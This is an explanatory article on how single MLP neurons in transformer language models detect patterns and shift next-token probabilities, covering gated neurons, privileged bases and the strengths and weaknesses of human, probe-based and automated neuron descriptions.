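# How single neurons in language models detect patterns and change next-word probabilities

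## What a neuron in a language model is

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. The layers share one design but differ in their weights, the numbers set by training. Each layer contains thousands of small units called neurons, named by loose analogy with nerve cells. A neuron takes in many numbers and outputs one, its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds at a given point in the text.

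Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often say that a neuron detects some pattern in the text so far and, when active, makes some next words more likely and others less likely. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, gave an influential early version of this description. The description makes several claims, and most of its terms ("detects", "active", "makes more likely") have technical meanings that depend on how a transformer works.

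### From a prefix to a prediction

The unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like" can continue with "does" but not "do", because its subject is "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the next word. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prefixes like this to study Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights.

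The model first splits the text into tokens. Suppose each of the six words is one token. The model looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector (here a list of 4,096 numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. This gives six vectors, one per position. Each is the starting state of the residual stream at its position, a running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Layers don't overwrite the stream, so a later layer has to remove what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative.

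Each of the model's 32 layers then makes two additions to the stream, one from attention and one from an MLP layer.

Attention moves information between positions. At the start, the vector at "like" is just the table entry for "like" and holds nothing about athletes or managers. The model predicts the next token from this last position, so attention has to bring the information that the subject is singular from four positions back. At each position, attention computes a set of weights over only that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold.

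The neurons are in the MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; many papers call it the feed-forward layer). This layer applies the same weights at every position, but processes each position separately. A neuron's only input is the vector at its own position, which the model first rescales to a standard size, so it has no access to the other five vectors. This limits which patterns in the text so far it can detect. For example, a neuron at the position of "like" can respond to whether the subject is singular or plural only if attention, in the same layer or an earlier one, has already brought that information into the vector at that position.

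After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "like" by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Arora and colleagues measured how well the model handled the grammar by subtracting the logit of the wrong verb form from the logit of the right one.

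### One neuron, written out

The original design of the MLP layer, which GPT-2 and other models of its generation use, has two weight matrices with a simple function between them. The first matrix turns the incoming vector into a longer list of numbers, the function acts on each number in the list separately, and the second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length. Papers usually print this as one line of matrix algebra, in which no individual neuron is visible. The same calculation, unit by unit, is:

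aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ)

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + c

Here x is the rescaled residual stream at one position and n is the number of neurons in the layer. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ, which is one row of the first matrix. The dot product kᵢ · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when x and kᵢ point in similar directions, near zero when their directions are unrelated, and negative when they point opposite ways. The constant bᵢ shifts the threshold. If bᵢ is strongly negative, the activation stays near zero unless the dot product is large. The function f turns the total into the activation aᵢ, which scales the neuron's output vector vᵢ, one column of the second matrix. The layer sums the scaled output vectors of all its neurons, plus a constant vector c, and adds the result to the residual stream.

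The letters k and v follow Geva and colleagues, who call the input vector a "key" and the output vector a "value". (The keys and values in attention are different.) They took the terms from an older design, the neural memory, which also stores pairs of vectors and returns a weighted sum. In a neural memory, the weights must sum to one, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight on the others. The weights in a transformer's MLP layer don't have to sum to one, so hundreds of neurons can be strongly active together.

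Training fixes kᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ, so afterwards only the activation aᵢ varies between texts and between positions within a text. The neuron therefore always adds a multiple of the same vector, vᵢ, and we can study separately which inputs make aᵢ large and how adding vᵢ affects the rest of the computation. The added vector stays in the stream until the unembedding, where it directly shifts the logits. It also passes through every later layer and can change what their attention and neurons do.

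The function f determines what "active" means. The simplest choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron with a poor match adds nothing. Geva's model uses ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version whose output dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, but never below about −0.17. In practice, a plain neuron of this kind either adds a positive multiple of its output vector to the stream or leaves the stream almost unchanged. The one-sentence description refers to this kind of neuron, which most current models no longer use.

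### The gated form in current models

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried MLP layers with three matrices instead of two. The layer multiplies the incoming vector by two different matrices, passes one of the results through a smooth function, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry before the final matrix. For a single neuron in the variant known as SwiGLU, without the constants, which many models drop, this gives:

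aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (kᵢ · x)

The new vector gᵢ is the gate vector. Like the GELU, Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. For moderately negative inputs, Swish is slightly negative, with a minimum of about −0.28.

To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of hidden units per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that the three matrices had as many parameters as the original two. On held-out text, the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. The gain is modest, but several gated variants showed it, and it was much larger than the variation between repeated shorter runs. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theory behind gated layers' success as poorly understood.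 Gated layers have largely replaced plain ones, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3 among the models that use SwiGLU.

The gate changes two things for anyone interpreting a neuron. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe both in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* and examine the neurons of twelve open models, all gated.

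A gated neuron has two input vectors, so it compares the stream with two directions at once. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with an imagined neuron whose gate vector stands for "the next token is a verb" and whose other input vector stands for the token "review". The neuron responds strongly only when the stream already carries an expectation of a verb and also points toward or away from "review". The pattern such a neuron detects is therefore a combination, and researchers who want to examine a single vector have to choose one. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) chose the gate vector to analyze the input side because the gate's value is mostly positive and so easier to interpret. They note that their method applies equally to the other vector.

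The activation can also be strongly negative. Suppose gᵢ · x is 3, which Swish turns into about 2.86. If kᵢ · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If kᵢ · x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the layer *subtracts* the output vector as strongly as it added it in the first case. In the imagined example, the neuron has opposite effects depending on whether the stream leans towards or against "review". If the gate value is −3 instead, Swish turns it into about −0.14, and the neuron contributes little whatever kᵢ · x is. But Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these small negative gate values clearly mattered, so treating Swish as a smooth ReLU can be misleading.

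Reversing the direction of both kᵢ and vᵢ leaves a gated neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two sign changes cancel. Whether its activation is positive or negative is therefore an accident of training. Plain neurons lack this symmetry. The standard picture, in which a high activation means "pattern present" and a low one means "pattern absent", fits older models better than newer ones, where a single neuron can have two kinds of strong response with opposite effects.

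### How many neurons there are

The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers times the width of each MLP layer's hidden list. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports 98,304 neurons for GPT-2 medium. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the number of layers and the width for the Llama 3 family, and the last three rows below show their products.

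| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues' Wikipedia model | 16 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

Every neuron has an activation at every position, so the six-token prefix about the athlete produces about 2.75 million activations in the 8B model. Anyone who examines neurons by hand sees only a tiny sample, such as the 160 neurons that Geva and colleagues had people annotate.

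These units also account for most of a model's weights. In the classic design, the hidden list is four times as long as the stream vector. If the stream vector has d numbers, the two MLP matrices hold 4d² weights each, or 8d² in total, while the four attention matrices hold d² each, or 4d² in total. The MLP layers therefore hold 8d² of the 12d² weights, which is why they are often said to make up two-thirds of a transformer. That figure leaves out the embedding and unembedding, which hold a large share of the weights in small models. In Geva's model, which has 247 million weights, the MLP share is a little over half.

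In Llama 3 8B, the MLP layers hold a larger share of the weights. The hidden list is 3.5 times as long as the stream vector, so each MLP layer has about 176 million weights. A ratio of about 2.7, two-thirds of the older ratio of four, would have kept a gated layer the same size as the older kind. Attention also uses fewer weights than before. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) lists the full settings for an 8-billion-weight model of this architecture. That model has only 8 sets of attention keys and values for 32 sets of queries, which gives about 42 million attention weights per layer. The MLP layers therefore hold 81% of the weights in the stack, or 70% of the whole model once the embedding and unembedding are included.

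Counting neurons is more complicated in the largest models of 2026. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common backbone behind DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, in which each layer has many MLPs side by side, called "experts", and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B, an early open example from 2024, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so each token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion weights. The experts are plain or gated MLPs, as *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (2026) notes, so the equations for a single neuron still apply. But a neuron in an expert that the router does not select contributes nothing at that position, however well the stream matches its input vectors. Geva, Gurnee, Gerstner and Schütze, Avrahamy,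 Arora and their co-authors all studied models without routing, which leaves open how far their findings apply to models with it.

### Why these units and not others

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, 4,096 per position in Llama 3.1 8B, but no single one of these coordinates should mean anything in particular, because nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes special. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through full matrices, which mix all the coordinates. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, so that every coordinate became a blend of the old ones, and build the reverse rotation into the matrices that read from it. The model would still give the same output for every text.

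Inside the MLP layer, rotating the numbers before the function f and rotating them back afterward can change the result, because f acts on each number separately. Suppose two ReLU neurons have totals of 1 and −1 before the function. The ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes roughly 1.41 and 0. The ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The calculation depends on which axes the function acts along, and those axes are the neurons. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis, because the architecture makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with them.

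The argument about the residual stream turned out to be incomplete. Tim Dettmers had observed that a few stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to twenty times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) saw the same thing in a model of 200 million weights, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. The outliers vanished from the stream, and these models performed as well as the ordinary one, so the model does not need the outliers. By elimination, they suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. In a later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, language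 models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam showed no privileged basis in the stream, which supports this explanation. The outliers are thus a by-product of training, and they give little reason to expect the stream's coordinates in general to have readable meanings.

Neurons can line up with meaningful quantities, but this is not guaranteed. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether they do in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search with the other copies' neurons replaced by random blends of neurons from the same layer. If the axes were arbitrary, real neurons should match no better than blends, but for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, the correlation exceeded the blended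 baseline by more than 0.5. The result only partly supports treating neurons as meaningful units, since nearly 99% of them fell short of that cut-off, which the researchers acknowledge is a matter of choice.

Arora and colleagues compared the two kinds of axes more directly, on the athlete-and-managers grammar task. They counted how many individual numbers inside Llama 3.1 8B must be kept, with the rest held at their average values, for the model to still give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one. They needed about a hundred times fewer when they picked from the neurons' activations than when they picked from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Those outputs are the same activations after one more matrix multiplication, which sums the neurons' contributions and so mixes them together. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the gap comes from the privileged basis,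 but the task is a narrow one.

### The claim in five parts

The idea that single neurons detect patterns and change next-word probabilities combines five claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a neuron might respond to a clear pattern but write a vector that has no interpretable effect on any word's probability.

1. **Neurons detect patterns.** For a given neuron there is some property of the preceding text, one that a person could describe, such that the neuron responds strongly when the property is present and does not when it is absent. Finding a common thread in the texts that excite a neuron most establishes only part of this.

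2. **The patterns change with depth.** Neurons in early layers respond to surface features such as a particular last word, and neurons in later layers to topic or meaning.

3. **Outputs raise and lower token probabilities.** A neuron's output vector favours some tokens over others when it meets the unembedding, and the model's predictions shift to match when the neuron is active.

4. **Many neurons combine into one prediction.** The equation makes the layer's output a sum. The empirical claim is that the sum usually matters, so that the next token seldom depends on one dominant neuron.

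5. **A single neuron is a useful thing to study.** This could be false even if everything else on the list were true. A model may spread one property over many neurons and use each neuron for several unrelated properties, an arrangement known as superposition, and then some other unit, such as a direction that cuts across many neurons, might explain more of what the model does.

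## What it means for a neuron to detect a pattern

To detect a pattern, a neuron must fire when the pattern is present and not fire when it is absent. "Firing" here means that the neuron's activation is above a chosen threshold. A neuron can meet one of these requirements while badly failing the other. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that meet both, scoring candidates with two standard measures.

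recall = positions with the pattern where the neuron fires ÷ all positions with the pattern

precision = positions with the pattern where the neuron fires ÷ all positions where the neuron fires

Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens, 1,000 of them in French, and we want to know whether either of two imagined neurons detects French.

| Neuron | Fires on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 French nouns | 100% | 20% |
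| B | all 1,000 French tokens and 4,000 Spanish or Italian ones | 20% | 100% |

Neuron A fires only on French text but not on most of it, while neuron B fires on all French text, but four in five of its activations are on other text. Gurnee and colleagues treat such results as clues to what a neuron responds to. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower pattern than the one tested, in this case French nouns. Low precision with high recall suggests either a broader pattern, such as Romance languages, or a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Many papers combine the two measures into the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Both neurons score 0.33, so the F1 score alone doesn't distinguish them.

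A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Precision also depends on how common the pattern is in the text. Neuron B fires on about 4% of the tokens that aren't French. In a text that was half French, its precision would be 96%.

Researchers who start from a written description of a neuron often use the two terms the other way around. They treat the description as a prediction and the neuron's firing as the truth, which swaps the denominators. All figures below follow the definitions above, so some appear under the other term in the original papers.

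### Reading the texts that activate a neuron most

The most common way to find a neuron's pattern is to run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and look for what they share. Geva and colleagues did this for ten neurons from each of their model's 16 layers. They computed each neuron's activation for every prefix of every sentence in WikiText-103, the Wikipedia text the model was trained on, and kept the top 25 prefixes per neuron. For each neuron, one graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes.

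The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. The top prefixes for one neuron in the first layer all ended in the word "substitutes". A neuron in layer 13 responded to prefixes that stop partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The prefixes for a neuron in the last layer were about television shows but shared no obvious wording.

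This is good evidence that the strongest activations aren't random, but weaker evidence for detection in the strict sense. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't fit well with the idea that each neuron has one pattern, and a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to recur three times among sentences drawn at random. Results from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) suggest that this is less unlikely than it sounds. As a control, two annotators looked for patterns in random sets of ten sentences, again requiring three matches. Both saw a pattern in 14% of these sets, and one of the two did in another 38%. Chance can hardly explain patterns in all 160 of Geva's neurons, but it may account for some of the 3.6 patterns found per neuron.

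The students saw only prefixes on which the neuron fired strongly, so their work bears on precision but not recall. Better annotation wouldn't fix this. If thousands of other prefixes ended in "substitutes" and left the neuron inactive, nobody would have noticed.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron fires on the first three, so the right description is "pet". The last column shows the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the description fits, divided by the number where the neuron fires, the description fits, or both.

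| Description | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three pictures that activate the neuron has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", because both descriptions fit all three. Relying on top examples therefore favors descriptions that are too broad. Testing only whether the neuron fires on things that fit the description has the opposite problem, because "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores even though each is too narrow.

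Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on the scoring methods. They took the correct labels for a concept and either randomly deleted half of them, which imitates a description that is too narrow, or added extra ones, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scoring methods passed both checks, including the F1 score, the overlap measure in the table, and plain correlation. Judging a description by the top examples alone did not pass both.

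### The same unit in different texts

A second problem with top examples is that they can suggest different patterns in different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads whole sentences rather than predicting the next word. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from a set of novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

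Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have reached a clear and confident answer about what unit 221 detects. The researchers call this an interpretability illusion. It wasn't limited to unit 221, since the units they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

They explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence becomes a point in a 768-dimensional space, and similar sentences lie close together. If you go far enough in almost any direction, the last few points you reach are likely to be neighbors, so they'll have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the last few points differ from one collection to the next. If so, random directions should look meaningful too, and both annotators found a pattern for 82% of them, against 80% of units.

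That comparison doesn't show whether MLP neurons do better than random directions, because the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer. As explained above, nothing in the architecture makes such coordinates special, so we should expect them to do no better than random directions. The study does show that a clear pattern in the top ten examples is poor evidence that the chosen unit is a natural one, because the method finds patterns almost everywhere.

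Some of the patterns were real. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of unit 275 rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the word-unit pairs the researchers checked showed a steady trend like this, but only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia collections. They advise testing any interpretation on several kinds of text. This objection applies less to Geva's result than to most, because that model was trained only on Wikipedia. The risk is greater for a model trained on the whole web and examined with one narrow collection.

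### Starting from the pattern

Sparse probing starts with a pattern instead of a neuron. The researcher labels many examples as having the pattern or not, then searches for the neurons that best separate the two groups. Because the examples include text with and without the pattern, the method measures both precision and recall.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input and estimates the probability that the pattern is present. An ordinary probe gives a weight to every neuron in the layer, so a good result shows only that the information is somewhere in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues allowed at most k neurons to have a weight other than zero. With k = 1, the probe is:

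probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·aᵢ + b))

Here aᵢ is the activation of the chosen neuron, and training sets the weight w and the constant b. The probe predicts "present" when the probability is above one half, which happens when w·aᵢ + b is above zero. For a positive w, that means aᵢ is above −b/w. A probe with k = 1 is therefore a threshold on a single neuron's activation, and its precision and recall are those of the neuron at that threshold.

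Finding the best single neuron is easy because there are only as many candidates as neurons. With k = 2, a layer of 4,096 neurons has more than 8 million possible pairs, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as k increases. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded neurons whose average activation barely differed between the two groups. For small k, they then used an optimization method that provably finds the best set. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time. They applied the method to more than 100 patterns, from verb tense to programming language, in seven models of the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

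The result depends heavily on what counts as a negative example. Suppose we're looking for a neuron that detects politicians. If the data consist of the names of politicians and other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will do very well, because the data include no phrases like "The Democratic Party", which it would also fire on. If the negatives are random tokens, hardly any of them are people, so a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. To isolate the intended pattern, the negatives have to include both people who aren't politicians and political text that isn't about a person. Even then, the neuron may be responding to some other correlate that the researcher hasn't thought of.

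Patterns that cover many tokens, such as French text, cause a similar difficulty. Comparing a neuron's average activation over whole French passages with its average over other passages can't show whether it fires on French in general, because a neuron that fires only on French nouns or only on French verbs will also have a high average in French passages.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether a text is Python code, but wrote that conclusive statements about a neuron responding to exactly one thing "remain methodologically out of reach". A probe can rule out rival explanations only if its data include examples that test them. The main advantage of reading top examples is that it can reveal patterns nobody thought to label, which a probe can't find.

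### Descriptions written by another model

Both approaches need a lot of human work, and a model can have millions of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tried to automate this work by having GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in three steps.

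1. **Explain.** GPT-2 XL processes 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from its training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 receives the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation listed next to every token, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives only the description and some excerpts that it hasn't seen, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
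3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. If aₜ is the real activation at token t and sₜ the simulated one, the score is the average of (aₜ − mean of a) × (sₜ − mean of s), divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Most descriptions scored badly. In its announcement of the same name, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8, and added that most of these neurons aren't very interesting. A later count found about 1,700 such neurons, or 0.6% of the total. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with a weaker model as the simulator, the average score was about 0.12.

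A low score is hard to interpret because the neuron may have no simple pattern, GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or the simulator may have made poor use of a good description. Lee and colleagues tested whether the format of the request was lowering scores by replacing the long lists of activations with plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but barely changed when GPT-4 wrote them. OpenAI found that human descriptions still scored higher than GPT-4's, so at least part of the shortfall in 2023 came from GPT-4's descriptions.

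Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the recall and precision of 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. To measure recall, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired on it. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and checked whether these fit the description.

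The neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings they fired on fit those descriptions. A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. A "color" neuron fired on "violet" but not on "magenta". The descriptions did better than random pairings of neurons and descriptions, with an average F1 score of 0.56 compared with zero, but these were the best 0.6% of the neurons.

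The precision figure may somewhat understate how accurate the descriptions are. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, but GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the strongest activations. A description could be right about those and still fail on the weak ones. This difference does less to explain the misses on "Thursday" and "magenta".

A description can score above 0.8 and still often be wrong because the score depends on so few excerpts. OpenAI's scoring used ten per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score will drop only if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts contain it, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p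 when p is small. If p is one in a thousand, the false description keeps a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

This is a milder form of the "animal" problem. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, also warns that counterexamples drawn at random are a weak test. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passes their checks when computed over all the data but fails when computed over a mixture of top and random examples. The weakness therefore comes from the choice of excerpts, not from correlation itself. A better test would use near misses, such as other years or other days of the week.

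Vague wording in the English descriptions is also part of the problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta or tomatoes. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether question marks count. Such descriptions make precision and recall hard to measure, because both require a definite boundary between text that fits the pattern and text that doesn't.

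### Whether the model uses what the neuron detects

A neuron could track a pattern perfectly without affecting the model's answers. Huang and colleagues tested for this by copying activations from one prompt to another. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model continues with 2001. They recorded a neuron's activation on this prompt, then ran the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

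They ran these kinds of tasks for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, which together cover 27% of OpenAI's descriptions. Swapping one neuron didn't change the answer in the predicted way in any task. They then swapped larger groups of neurons, chosen in different ways. Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations were high on the right tokens and low on the others did much better than either. In the first layer, the best 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

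These results are stronger evidence against GPT-4's descriptions than against the idea that neurons detect patterns. Neurons that measurably followed a pattern did affect the model's answers, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to which neurons those were. Changing a single neuron may have failed only because many other neurons carry the same information and outweigh the change. In that case, each neuron could still be a detector, even if it can't determine the answer alone.

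### Larger models and better descriptions

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls the 2023 method seminal and lists several successors. In the largest, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model in the athlete example, for about 5 cents per neuron.

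Their main improvement was to generate many descriptions for each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron in the last layer, the first description was "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something", which sounds plausible but scored 0.08. Another description, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The neuron responded to spelling, but the word "stable" had made it look like it responded to a concept.

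On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those of a human expert, one of the researchers, scored 0.55. Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator used for scoring on machine-written descriptions, which could have favored the automated ones. With a different simulator, the automated descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, which shows that the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator. Comparing 0.61 with OpenAI's scores therefore can't show whether Llama's neurons are easier to describe, because the model, the text and the simulator all differ.

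The scoring also has the same limitation, since it uses 20 top excerpts and five random ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not cover a neuron's weaker activations, and that some of the behavior they wanted to explain depended on these. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Sorting examples by sign

Llama's neurons are gated, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore collected the excerpts with the most positive and most negative activations for each neuron and described the two sets separately. One neuron's most positive activations came from text about the east, such as the eastern Sierra and the East Coast, and its most negative came from text about the Pacific Northwest, a pattern that the positive excerpts alone would not have revealed.

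*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) shows that two sets aren't enough, because a gated neuron multiplies two numbers that can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations.

| Gate value gᵢ · x | Other input kᵢ · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, can be large |
| positive | negative | negative, can be large |
| negative | positive | negative, usually small |
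| negative | negative | positive, usually small |

The first and last rows both produce a positive activation, but for opposite reasons. In a list sorted by activation, the large values from the first row fill all the top places, so the last row never appears. The tool GLUScope lists the top 16 examples for each combination separately and shows how often each combination occurs. Gerstner and Schütze ran it on OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, using about 20 million tokens of text.

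Their main example is a neuron in the last layer whose output vector points towards the token "again" and whose two input vectors point away from it. When the gate and the other input were both positive, the case an ordinary tool would show, they could find no pattern. The strongest example was on the word "door" and the next was on the end of "volcanoes". When the gate was positive and the other input negative, the next word was often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

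The clear pattern was in the last row of the table, where both inputs were negative. There, "again" was usually the right next word or at least a plausible one, as after "once". This makes sense given the weights. If the model is already likely to predict "again", the stream points away from both input vectors, so both inputs are negative and their product is a small positive number. The neuron then adds a little more of "again". These activations are rare and much weaker than the neuron's strongest ones, so a method that looks only at the extremes would have missed them. Yet this pattern is the only thing the neuron does that a person can easily describe.

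For a gated neuron, researchers have to compute precision and recall separately for each combination of signs. The evidence for this comes from one carefully chosen neuron, and it's unclear in how many others the clearest pattern is similarly hidden.

### Evidence beyond top examples

In 2026, Avrahamy and colleagues tried to avoid the bias of top examples by starting from a neuron's weights. They split the weights into several directions with separate meanings, described each direction, and merged the results into one description of the neuron. In direct comparisons, these descriptions won two to three times as often as ones built from top examples following Choi and colleagues' method.

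They also ran a test modeled on Huang's. A language model wrote 40 texts that fit the description of one direction and 40 that didn't, and the description passed if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the first group. Between 46% and 71% of descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. This is progress, but the test is lenient because it only requires a difference between two averages, which is one of the measures that failed the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues. A description can pass even if the neuron misses many of the texts that fit it and fires on many that don't.

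A high score for a neuron's description doesn't guarantee that the neuron detects only one pattern. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, whose description had an automated score of 0.93. The neuron responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

To describe a small group of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives the describing model up to 100 passages, each with Llama's top three predictions before and after the group is removed. The describing model then describes both the typical text and how removing the group changes the prediction. These descriptions therefore include causal effect, which OpenAI's lacked. But the evidence concerns groups of neurons that matter together, so it can't establish what any single neuron in a group detects.

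## Which patterns neurons detect at each depth

Geva and colleagues had their students describe the patterns behind 160 neurons and label each pattern as "shallow", such as a recurring word or phrase, or "semantic", a recurring topic. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine of the model's 16 layers, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 up. Some neurons fit both labels, such as one in layer 6 that responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases". A neuron in layer 10 responded to statements that someone or something belongs to a group, such as "a part of the Indian delegation", whatever the exact wording.

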